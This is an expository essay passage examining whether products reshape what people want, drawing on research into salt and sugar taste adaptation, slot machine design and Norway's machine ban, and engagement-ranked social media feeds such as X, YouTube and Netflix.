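Shorter studies also fail to support the agencies' theory, and some evidence points the opposite way. Bielat, Rogers and Appleton (2025), in *Effects of a six-day, whole-diet sweet taste intervention*, found that changing people's diets for six days affected neither how pleasant they found sweet food nor how much of it they ate. Appleton also worked on the Sweet Tooth trial. After a single day of mostly sweet food, people tended to want savoury snacks more and sweet ones less, according to *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy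 intake and body weight*. This looks like ordinary satiety and fades quickly.

One result is consistent with a small effect. *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health* reports a six-month trial by Mah and colleagues in which Americans who kept drinking their usual full-sugar drinks lost some of their liking for less sweet ones, while those who switched to less sweet versions liked them as much as before. The Mexican groups showed no significant change in liking, and the trial tested only drinks.

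The evidence on fat is more limited. According to the same review, low-fat diets make people more sensitive to the taste of fat, and four weeks of a high-fat diet made lean people less sensitive to it. *Confection Confusion* reports that high-fat diets have been associated with a stronger preference for fatty foods. Researchers disagree about whether rich food also dulls the brain's response to ordinary pleasures, which is part of the wider dispute over reward blunting.

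### How people learn tastes

The simplest way for taste to adapt is mere exposure, in which people come to like a food because they have encountered it often. Čad and colleagues consider this well documented for particular foods and flavours, and their own participants liked familiar test foods more than unfamiliar ones (48 versus 41 out of 100). The learning appears to be narrow, however. They found only two studies in which long exposure to sweetness raised liking for it, and in both the test foods closely resembled what people had been eating.

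In flavour-nutrient learning, a person comes to like a flavour because calories have followed it. This is a reason for caution about the Sweet Tooth trial, where sweetness was a poor guide to energy because the diets had similar calories per gram and some of the sweet products contained low-calorie sweeteners. A snack that always combines the same flavour with a lot of fat and sugar would produce this learning far more reliably, but the trial did not test such a snack.

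Exposure in infancy could have larger effects than exposure in adulthood. Newborns are indifferent to salt or reject it, and begin to prefer salty water to plain water at about four to six months. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* describes this preference as learned. The Institute of Medicine thinks it may come partly from the maturing of taste cells, although it also cites evidence that babies who eat more salt like it more. The clearest human cases are babies who lost a dangerous amount of sodium and may like salt more for the rest of their lives.

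The long-term evidence for ordinary diets is indirect. A Dutch trial randomised infants to low or normal sodium for their first six months. Fifteen years later the low-sodium group had lower blood pressure, which would fit a weaker taste for salt, but nobody measured their taste. Makers of baby food removed nearly all the added salt more than thirty years before the committee wrote, but no one collected data on whether children's tastes changed as a result. For sugar, a study found less diabetes among people who had been babies during wartime-style rationing almost six decades earlier. The study suggests that they acquired a lifelong weaker preference for sweetness, but this is a guess about the cause. A separate study found no link between babies' exposure to sweet tastes and their liking for them up to a year of age.

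### Why salt and sweetness might differ

One biological explanation is that people like sweetness from birth but salt only later, so experience may have more influence on how much salt they prefer. Some researchers answer that the liking for salt also evolved but takes some months to appear.

The size of the dietary change doesn't fully explain the trials' different results. The salt trials made large cuts, and the Sweet Tooth trial made modest ones. But Wise's participants cut sugar by 40%, within the 30–50% range that the Institute of Medicine gives for the sodium cut in Bertino's study, and their liking did not change.

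A more promising difference is what the participants ate. People on a low-sodium diet eat less salty versions of bread and soup, and researchers then test them on soup and crackers. In the six-month Sweet Tooth trial, the low-sweetness group ate savoury biscuits and nuts, while the high-sweetness group ate chocolate spread and fruit biscuits. The groups ate different foods rather than more and less sweet versions of the same ones. If people learn how salty a soup or how sweet a cake should be, they would learn a new standard from the salt diets but not from the Sweet Tooth diets. Mah's trial did use less sweet versions of the same drinks, and it produced the only hint of a shift.

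That would also fit the narrowness of the mere exposure effect. Researchers could test it by halving the sugar in a few everyday products for some months, then measuring how much people like those products and unfamiliar ones. If liking shifted only for the reduced-sugar products, the contrast between salt and sweetness would come largely from how scientists have studied them.

### The four questions for food

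People eat more ultra-processed food than the ordinary food it replaces, by several hundred kilocalories a day in Hall's ward study and by less in the UPDATE trial. The comparison is fair by the standard set for the phone and the book on a high shelf, because the researchers supplied both diets free and in excess. It is less certain that the food is a superstimulus in Tinbergen's sense. If people eat it faster but don't enjoy it more, they may eat more of it because it is easy to swallow.

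People stop overeating soon after they stop eating engineered food. Hall's participants went straight from one diet to the other, and Dicken and colleagues note that the order made no significant difference to their calories or weight. Two weeks on engineered food did not leave people eating more of the plain food that followed. The UPDATE trial leaves open whether longer exposure has an effect. Participants kept to the minimally processed diet 92% of the time when it came first and 79% when it came second, which could mean that eight weeks of ultra-processed food had made plain food harder to accept. Adherence to the ultra-processed diet also fell when it came second, but only from 93% to 87%, so general fatigue with the trial would explain less than half of the drop on the minimally processed diet. But more people dropped out of the minimally processed diet when it came first (six) than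 when it came second (four), and the adherence figures come from the incomplete food diaries.

Salt is the clearest case of a food changing how much people want other foods. In Blais's study, the same people found the same soup more or less attractive depending on what else they had been eating. The study kept the choices fixed and used a control group, as the opening section proposed for measuring a preference shift. A salty diet makes plain soup taste worse, so people on it lose some enjoyment as well as gaining some. The change is confined to salt, though, and may not outlast the diet. Researchers have found nothing comparable for sweetness in adults.

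Modern food companies are harder to blame for the taste for salt. Estimated sodium intake in France and Britain in 1850 was 4,000–5,000 mg a day, within the range of many countries today, and people were salting food to preserve it thousands of years earlier. Companies that tune their products to the bliss point sustain that taste, and the experiments suggest they could also lower it.

Whether people would endorse a taste they have acquired depends partly on when they are asked. The Arctic explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson lived with Inuit groups who added no salt to their food. At first he found the food insipid and craved salt, but within a few months the craving had gone, and he found salted food unpalatable when he tried it again. He would have defended his taste both before and after the change. A person who cares about her blood pressure has a reason to prefer the low-salt taste whichever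 taste she has now, and she loses pleasure only temporarily if her bliss point follows her diet.

Food makers can also change people's tastes without telling them. People usually don't notice a change in saltiness of less than about 10%, although some foods lose their appeal with smaller cuts. Six successive cuts of 5% remove about 26% of the salt, and in one study bakers cut the salt in bread by a quarter in small steps without customers noticing. The curve at the start of this section shows why small steps work. If a single cut of 25% lowers liking by 25 units, a cut of 5% lowers it by one, and if the bliss point adjusts to each cut before the next, customers are never more than one unit below their peak. All the bakers have to take part, since a customer who can buy the old loaf next door will notice the difference. Six increases of 5% would add 34%, also without customers noticing. A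 customer whose taste has changed in either direction without her knowledge has not endorsed the change, because she does not know how it arose. Bakers could tell their customers afterwards and ask which loaf they prefer.

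## Slot machines

A slot machine takes a bet, spins a set of reels printed with symbols, and pays out if the right symbols stop on the payline, a line across the window. On the mechanical machines of the 1890s, the odds depended on the reels. Since the 1980s a computer chip has determined the result of each spin, so players can no longer work out their chances by looking at the reels. They also cannot easily detect a change in the odds, just as the customers did not notice that their bread had less salt.

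### How the machine sets the odds

The chip contains a random number generator, which runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second, according to *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019). When the player bets, the machine takes the generator's current value and displays the matching symbols. The chip has already fixed the result when the reels spin, and practice doesn't improve the odds.

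Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning the number of bets between wins varies unpredictably around an average. The psychologist B. F. Skinner made such schedules famous through his work on learning. They are powerful partly because losing streaks carry little information. If a vending machine fails to deliver once, the buyer knows something is wrong. But if a slot machine pays on one bet in ten, a run of 20 losses has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the player has no particular reason to stop. Critics see the same schedule in social media feeds, and some have made the comparison with casinos in court.

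The chip also lets makers use virtual reels. Suppose a machine has three reels, each with 22 stops, one of which shows the jackpot symbol. If every stop were equally likely, the chance of three jackpot symbols would be 1 in 22³, or 1 in 10,648. If the maker instead programs a virtual reel of 64 stops for each physical reel, and assigns each virtual stop to a physical one, with only one assigned to the jackpot symbol, the chance falls to 1 in 64³, or 1 in 262,144. The physical reels look the same, so a player who counted the symbols would overestimate her chances by a factor of about 25.

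Long odds let the maker advertise a bigger prize. On a $1 bet, a $10,000 jackpot would cost an average of 94 cents a spin with the ordinary reels and under 4 cents with the virtual ones. The mapping can also make the jackpot symbol appear more often just above or below the payline. If the maker assigns one virtual stop to the symbol and six to the blank on each side of it, the symbol lands beside the line 12 times as often as on it. If all stops were equally likely, it would land beside the line only twice as often as on it.

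### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, studied near misses on a simplified machine with two reels of six symbols. Either the player or the computer picked a symbol on the left reel, and the player won 50p if the right reel stopped on the same symbol. One spin in six was a win, and two in six were near misses, in which the right reel stopped one position away.

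After each spin, 40 volunteers rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. Near misses pleased them less than clear misses but, when they had picked the symbol themselves, made them want to play more. The effect came mainly from spins on which the symbol passed through the payline and stopped just beyond it. In brain scans of another 15 volunteers, near misses raised activity in some of the reward regions that wins also activated. The ratings resemble the separation of wanting from liking in Berridge's rats, although a stated wish to continue is weaker evidence of wanting than lever pressing.

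Clark and colleagues suggest a reason for the effect. In target practice, a shot that just misses shows that the shooter is improving, so a learning system that values near misses helps her. A near miss on a slot machine looks the same but doesn't help predict the next spin. If this is right, the near miss is the part of the machine closest to Tinbergen's rod, because it triggers a normally useful response in a setting where that response doesn't help.

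Whether near misses keep people playing is much less certain. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the experiments that researchers usually cite and found problems in most of them. In one, by Kassinove and Schare, the wins secretly stopped and players could continue for as long as they liked. After that, players who had earlier seen near misses on 30% of spins made about 10 bets on average, compared with about 6 for those who had seen them on 15% and about 7 for those who had seen them on 45%. But the results varied so widely within each group that the averages may mislead. In another, by Côté and colleagues, a win followed 9 of the 12 near misses in the first phase, so near misses predicted wins, which they never do in a casino. Several attempts to replicate the effect failed.

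Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests and found that near misses did not make pigeons or people persist longer. The test may be too insensitive to detect a real effect, however. In their third experiment, pigeons clearly learned that a symbol was reliably paired with food, but the symbol did not prolong their responding either.

Near misses may distort players' sense of how often they win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which near misses led players to report more wins.

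### Losses with winning sounds

Modern video machines let a player bet on many paylines at once. If a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines and one line pays 5 credits, the machine plays winning sounds and animations, even though she has lost 15 credits. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* calls this a loss disguised as a win, a term from the psychologist Mike Dixon and his colleagues.

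Betting on more lines produces more of these losses, as a simplified machine shows. Suppose each line independently has a 1 in 10 chance of paying 9 credits for every credit bet on it. On average, the machine returns 90% of the money staked, whether the player bets on one line or 20. The table gives the expected outcomes of 100 spins.

| Lines played | Nothing back | Less back than she bet | More back than she bet |
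|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

With 20 lines, the player hears winning sounds on 88 spins and loses money on 68. Lines on a real machine share symbols, so their results are not independent, but the pattern is similar. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that players who bet on the maximum number of lines get more disguised losses than real wins. It also reports that Dixon and colleagues measured novice players' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and found that the response to disguised losses was as strong as the response to wins and stronger than the response to ordinary losses.

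The winning sounds appear to be part of the reason players react to disguised losses as if they were wins. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, replaced the winning sound after these losses with a negative one on a realistic simulator. Players' pauses before betting again became more like their pauses after ordinary losses. Players also gave lower estimates of how often they had won, though only under some conditions.

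Designers understood the effect. *Digital Gambling* (Schull, 2005), an anthropologist's study of machine gamblers and designers in Las Vegas, quotes designer Nathan Leland: "Positive reinforcement hides loss."

### Speed and absorption

A player's average loss per hour is her stake multiplied by the number of spins per hour and by the house edge, the average share of each bet that the casino keeps. According to Schull, casinos in Nevada could usually choose video slots with an edge between 3% and 12%. Pulling a handle allows about 300 spins an hour and pressing a button about 600, while experienced players reach 900. At $0.50 a spin and a 10% edge, these speeds cost the player an average of $15, $30 and $45 an hour.

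The edge applies to every bet, including bets made with earlier winnings. At a 10% edge, a player who puts in $20 and plays until it is gone stakes $200 on average, which is 400 spins, or 40 minutes. At a 5% edge, she gets 80 minutes. The industry calls this playing time "time on device", and designers lengthen it in many small ways. Banknote slots and credits save players from stopping to feed in coins. One company angled its screens at 38 degrees so that players would not slouch and tire. Another made video poker that deals faster to faster players, then had to speed it up because some still found it slow.

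The heavy players Schull interviewed wanted to keep playing more than they wanted to win. They described "the zone", a state in which they lost awareness of time, money and their own bodies. Mollie, a video poker player in Schull's later book *Addiction by Design*, compared it to being in the eye of a storm. Some players found winning a nuisance. One, Sharon, said she would rather spend two hours losing a jackpot than cash it out, because cashing out meant waiting. By the end she no longer looked at her cards and watched only her credits rise and fall.

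Gardner Grout, a designer at Silicon Gaming, said at the start of his interview that the company wanted to make the most entertaining machines. He later conceded that the company's most dedicated customers did not want entertainment and that bonus games interrupted them. The company shortened its animations. Some Australian machines even offered an automatic mode in which the player just watched. In South Carolina, where the machines had no such mode, players jammed the play button down with a toothpick.

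Schull's interviews show what intense attachment to the machine is like, but not how common it is. She spoke to people who had played for up to 17 hours at a stretch, whereas a tourist who spends $20 on a Saturday night may want only a small chance of a large prize.

### Norway without slot machines

Norway removed its slot machines in 2007, which gives a rare view of what players do without them. In 2001 the country had about 19,000 machines, many in shops and bus stations. Fekjaer, writing before the removal, complained that Norwegians could hardly buy a loaf of bread without passing one and that a player could lose more than $60 a minute. The government banned the machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed them a year later. Starting in 2009, the state gambling company installed about a fifth as many new terminals, which required a personal card and capped each player's losses.

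*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used twice-yearly telephone surveys to estimate the share of people who had gambled in the previous 12 months.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
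| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Few players seem to have replaced the machines at first. The rise in bingo and foreign websites was tiny compared with the fall in slot play. By 2008, though, Norwegian gamblers' annual losses on other games had risen by about 1.5 billion kroner, a little over a quarter of what players had lost on the machines in 2005, though some of that rise might have happened anyway. Total gambling losses were 11.7 billion kroner in 2005, 45% of it (about 5.3 billion) on slot machines, and 7.9 billion in 2008.

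*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former machine players through the ban and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterward, with no sign that they had switched to other gambling. It compared them a couple of months before the ban and four months after it, so it could not capture changes that took longer.

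Evidence on problem gambling in the whole population is mixed. Calls to the national helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. In surveys, the share of people with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems was 5.5% in 2005, 3.6% in 2008, 4.4% in 2010 and 3.0% in 2013, although the survey methods varied. *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban*, by the research institute SINTEF, reports that the institute's surveys found no significant change, with 0.7% of people having a gambling problem in early 2007 and 0.8% in 2008. These surveys were too small to detect a change smaller than a halving or doubling, and the first took place after the ban on banknotes, when gambling had already begun to fall. The helpline figures and the panel make a real reduction in problem gambling likely, but its size is uncertain.

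In a 2009 follow-up, SINTEF interviewed people with gambling problems recruited through newspaper advertisements. Seventeen were still playing the machines when the ban came. Nine of them then quit or cut down sharply, and eight gambled as much as before or more, mostly on online slots and bingo machines. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports a similar shift to sports betting and online games among people in treatment.

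Online casinos have since brought back much of the old product. *Hjelpelinja 2025* (Hjelpelinjen, 2026) reports that first-time calls about gambling to the national helpline rose 44% in a year, from 439 to 630. Online casino games accounted for nearly all of the increase. These callers may not have played in shops before 2007, and a generation of phone users may have acquired the habit independently.

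### Choice and vulnerability

The industry usually argues that adults choose this entertainment freely. Thirty dollars is not an outlandish price for an hour's fun, and most customers come to no harm. In Australia, about 85% of people who play the machines at least weekly are not problem gamblers, according to Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues. *Problem Gambling*, a book chapter that favours tighter regulation, accepts that relaxed rules have benefited many people who like to gamble.

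Even so, a product that leaves about one in seven regular customers with a gambling problem needs a stronger defence than most. Players' free choice is also less informed than it looks, since they can't see the virtual reels and may count losses as wins. A machine could display its odds and the player's net losses without changing the games. If players then bet just as much, the industry's case would be stronger.

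Its other argument is that the vulnerability comes first, and that people in trouble with slot machines would have got into trouble with something else. SINTEF found that 14% of former weekly players reported alcohol or drug misuse in the past year, compared with 1% or less of those who had played less often. But that 14% is only five people, and the survey does not show which problem came first. In the Norwegian interviews, the eight gamblers who moved to other games support the argument, and the nine who cut down count against it. Vulnerability probably has a lot to do with who is harmed, but for many of those people, access to a machine also matters.

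### Did the machines change what players wanted?

Slot machines draw more gambling than the games they compete with. In Nevada they occupied 45% of gambling floor space in 1980 and 77% by 2004, when they earned more than twice as much as all other games combined. Part of the difference is convenience, since a machine needs no dealer and no other players. Experiments such as the one by Scarfe and colleagues isolated a single feature, but they measured pauses and estimates rather than hours played or money spent.

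The fall in Norwegian gambling suggests that many players stopped wanting to play once the machines were gone, though a ban can remove the opportunity to play without removing the desire. *Using the Synthetic Control Method* describes a better test in South Dakota, which banned its machines for three months and then allowed them back. Inquiries about treatment dropped quickly during the ban and rose again afterward, though not to their earlier level. Evidently some people either still wanted to play during the ban or had cue-triggered wanting, which faded when the machines were gone and returned when they saw one again.

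The machines may also have increased the desire for other kinds of gambling. The panel study found that former machine players also cut back on other games, and interprets this as a sign that one kind of gambling encourages another. The population figures are weaker evidence, because gambling was also falling in Sweden and Denmark. Norwegians who quit told SINTEF that they had more money and more time for friends and family. Their accounts show that playing had displaced these things, but not that it had made them care less about them.

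Of 35 people in SINTEF's survey who had played the machines at least weekly, more than half were glad they were gone. One man with a gambling problem said the ban had saved his life, and others said they could go about in public without feeling drawn to the machines. People who are relieved to lose an opportunity they regularly took have a self-control problem, and what they want on reflection may never have changed. The ban seems to have mattered little to occasional players, nearly all of whom said it had made no difference to their finances.

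The best evidence for a preference shift comes from Schull's interviews. Several players said that the choices and graphics attracted them at first but later stopped mattering, until they wanted only to continue. If their memories are right, they came wanting a game or a prize and ended up wanting absorption. They could instead have discovered something they would always have liked, but that is hard to believe of Sharon, who spoke of "strapping yourself into a machine and staying there until you lose."

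## Engagement-ranked feeds: what they select for and what users say they want

An algorithmic feed uses a ranking system to select and order different posts for each person, whereas a slot machine offers every player much the same game. Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, a few thousand in the case of X. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

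score = w(like) · P(like) + w(reply) · P(reply) + …

For example, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 20.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04 |

Post A might be a friend's holiday photo, and post B an insulting claim about the reader's home town that she feels she has to correct. She might well say she would rather see the photo, but the formula doesn't include that preference. Post B comes first whenever a reply is worth more than 1.5 times as much as a like, so the order depends on both the company's weights and her behaviour.

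X (formerly Twitter) has published more of its ranking system than its rivals have. It describes a post's score as a weighted combination of engagement probabilities predicted by its model, Phoenix. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the code released in 2023, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. The weights released in August 2026 are 0.5 and 5, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code. The model now predicts about sixty kinds of behaviour, and some have negative weights, such as −234 for reporting a post. If post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.27 under the 2026 weights, post B ranks higher. If the model also predicted a 0.1% chance that the reader would report post B, its score would fall by 0.234 to 0.036, and post A would rank higher.

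The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, but people often read them as applying to actions already taken. The title *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) is Russian for "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like," and a similar claim held that one report cancels 468 likes. Both figures are correct only as ratios between the weights. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score, so a high weight on replies does not show that X values a reply ten times as much as a like.

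X's published code is still incomplete. Researchers told Engadget that an earlier release, in January 2026, did not offer the kind of transparency they needed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release added the weights and filters, but X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outsiders also lack the predictions for real users, so they cannot tell from the weights alone which posts the formula favours and have to collect people's feeds to find out.

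### From clicks to watch time

A company can also change which behaviour it predicts. YouTube's early system relied heavily on the share of people who clicked on a video. Around 2011 and 2012, the company switched to watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe this as the most widely noted change in YouTube's history.

Suppose 1,000 people see the thumbnails of two videos. The first has a misleading title and gets 200 clicks, but each viewer watches for only half a minute, for a total of 100 minutes. The second gets 80 clicks, and each viewer watches for six minutes, for a total of 480 minutes. Ranking by clicks favours the first video, while ranking by watch time favours the second.

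This is the usual defence of the change, and it is good but incomplete. Gamba and colleagues add a second explanation, which is that longer sessions leave more room for advertisements and YouTube was trying to make its advertising business viable at the time. Both explanations can be true, and both give a reason to rank the misleading video lower. They differ on a video that people watch to the end and then wish they had skipped, because watch time counts it as a success.

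TikTok adopted similar signals. In 2021 it reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own study compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

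In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

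The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| Rating | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
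| Wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a ranked tweet would be angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time, but users would prefer it only about 52% of the time, or about 45% for political tweets. The ranked tweets made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey. The researchers had expected them to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

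Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Their behaviour therefore suggests that they prefer the ranked feed, but when asked, they barely prefer it overall and prefer the chronological feed on politics. People may enjoy political fights more than they admit in a questionnaire, and the study can't rule that out. But that explanation would also need to account for why the same people were content with the rest of what the ranking chose.

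Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from each person's answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. The tweets in this feed were happier than those in Twitter's ranking, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and politically hostile.

Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed calmer, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, and readers viewed their opponents no more favourably than they did after seeing Twitter's ranking. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward the other side greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more of their own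 side.

The stated-preference result comes from a pool of only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen. Civil tweets from the other political side may have been scarce in that pool, but a real platform could search millions. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline too, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

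### Why longer sessions can mislead a well-meaning platform

The survey measured the gap between users' behaviour and their stated wants at one point in time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which the opening section used to compare two forty-video evenings, explains how a platform could widen that gap unintentionally. They call p, the chance that the viewer's impulsive side starts the next video, the "moreishness" of the content.

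The viewer from that section wants ten videos worth 5 each. Each takes time she values at 1, so she gains 40 when p = 0. If the platform can change only p, the moreishness of its content, every increase adds unwanted videos, so she watches more and gains less. At p = 0.976 she watches 50 videos and gains nothing. Beyond that point her reflective side, which knows roughly what an evening on the app is worth, stops opening it, and she watches none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net gain.

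Content that is hard to stop watching is often better too. Suppose each video is worth 5 + 2.5p, where p measures how hard it is to stop watching.

| Feed | p | Videos watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive viewing | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Best for her | 0.8 | 14 | 56 |
| Most engaging | 0.985 | 75 | 0 |

If a user gets happier with each video up to the 14th and less happy with each one after that, the platform is right to treat longer sessions as a sign that she is happier only up to 14 videos. It can't tell from session length alone when she has reached that point. Autoplay is ambiguous in the same way, since it does little harm when she wanted to watch the next video anyway.

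In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit at all, so the platform can learn more about what a user values from her return visits than from how long she stays. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of users' returns in this way.

The best available estimate of how much viewing is impulsive in practice is the 31% of social media use that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attributed to self-control problems. In the model, starting from p = 0, that share means 4.5 unwanted videos for every ten wanted ones. The viewer whose videos are worth 5 each would still gain 35.5. If they were worth only 1.4 each, the wanted videos would bring her 4 and the unwanted ones would take away 4.5, so she would be better off without the app. Whether the same amount of overuse is a nuisance or a reason to quit therefore depends on how much she values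 the videos. The two models differ, though, and Allcott and his colleagues also found that social media use is habit-forming, which the model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out.

Neither model covers people who use a platform because everybody else does. At a school, for example, a student's well-being might be −1 if everyone uses an app, −3 if she alone goes without it, and 0 if nobody has it. Each student then uses the app, and her reflective side agrees with the decision, but she would prefer that the app did not exist. A screen-time limit would not help her, and neither her viewing nor her return visits would reveal the problem. To find it, a researcher would have to ask what she would choose if her classmates quit at the same time.

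### How much work it takes to steer a feed

Users often try to correct a feed by skipping what they do not want more of. Ali Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user must plan for this to be worthwhile. In his model, a user's reflective side decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm tries to maximize engagement time and infers the user's type from what she accepts.

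One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to an average of ten songs when she accepts the singer and four when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts calm music, the service gets more listening by offering it only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten is four. So she has to turn down songs she likes to get the calm music she wants.

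Whether refusing benefits her depends on her patience. Suppose each refusal leaves her 1 point worse off, the service switches to calm recommendations after ten refusals, and each of those is worth 0.5 points more to her than the singer was. She needs 20 of them to make up the 10 points she lost, so refusing makes sense only if she looks more than 30 recommendations ahead. If she is less patient, she does better by giving in, and the service keeps recommending the singer. Shirali proves that every type of user in his model faces a threshold of this kind.

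A small, slightly tiresome control can considerably reduce how far ahead a user needs to look. If she could accept the singer's song and press a button to signal that she doesn't want more, and each press lowered her utility by 0.05, ten presses would lower it by 0.5. One calm recommendation would make up for that, so she would need to look only about 11 recommendations ahead. The button works because pressing it takes a little effort, so few people would press it without meaning it.

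The result is a theorem about idealised users. The algorithm in the model knows how each type of user behaves, and each user's interests stay fixed during a session. If most listeners want the singer, the service will start by assuming that a given user does too. Some users respond by acting on behalf of others. In a survey of 100 people in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The paper's analysis suggests that organised groups can improve recommendations for people with minority tastes, and that a platform which profits from engagement gains from the campaign even when the participants intend it as a protest.

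### The case that better ranking serves existing tastes

The opposing view is that better recommendations raise use because they help people find more of what they already like. The best evidence for it comes from Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at the company, analysed an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made over the next 60 days.

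The improved system raised the number of plays by 0.62% and viewing hours by 0.37%, which is about 27 extra seconds a day for someone who watches two hours daily. The number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%, so the gain did not come simply from longer runs of the same series. Viewing also moved away from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles.

Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a system recommends whatever is popular when it can't predict someone's taste well. A viewer who would most enjoy a little-known Danish drama is shown this month's hit, loses interest and turns the television off. A better system predicts from the same data that she would like the drama, and she watches it. She watches more, but her tastes haven't changed. Of the four explanations for the forty videos, this is a satisfied want, perhaps with some new information.

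Most quality measures rose. The number of titles that people watched for at least 15 minutes on the first day, or to the end if they were shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the increase was the same at 30 and 45 minutes. People also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. The share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to extra plays of titles that people would otherwise have skipped. They conclude that viewers found more titles they liked and that the average match was about as good as before.

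The Netflix experiment is strong evidence that ranking can raise engagement without making viewing worse. It is weaker evidence about tastes, because the explanation assumes fixed tastes and the experiment did not test whether they changed. Nobody asked subscribers how much they had planned to watch, and both groups had a recommender, so the result concerns two months of improvements and not the whole system. Netflix also differs from a free feed of short clips because it trains its system on signals chosen to predict whether members keep subscribing, and renewing a subscription is closer to a reflective decision than letting the next clip play.

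### What the feeds change

In Twitter's own tests, people used the ranked feed more than the chronological one. Part of that difference comes from the larger pool of posts rather than from the ranking itself, because a ranked feed can draw on the entire platform, while a chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the person already follows.

Allcott and his colleagues found habits that suggest some of the pull outlasts a change in circumstances. A feed can also have lasting effects without changing what anyone wants. If someone follows twenty accounts that the ranking showed her and then switches to the chronological feed, she will keep seeing their posts until she unfollows them. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets, so their study cannot show whether readers' lower opinion of the other side persisted. Experiments on political attitudes have tested that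 directly. Ranking systems might also increase engagement by changing what users respond to, but researchers have explored this mainly in simulations.

The political tweets are the clearest evidence that users did not endorse the ranking, since people said they did not want the ones it selected. But these are stated preferences from people who had not been told how the ranking worked. Twitter let users switch from the ranked feed to the chronological one, but that choice covered the whole feed. Someone who liked the football tweets in the ranked feed but disliked the political ones had no way to express that preference.

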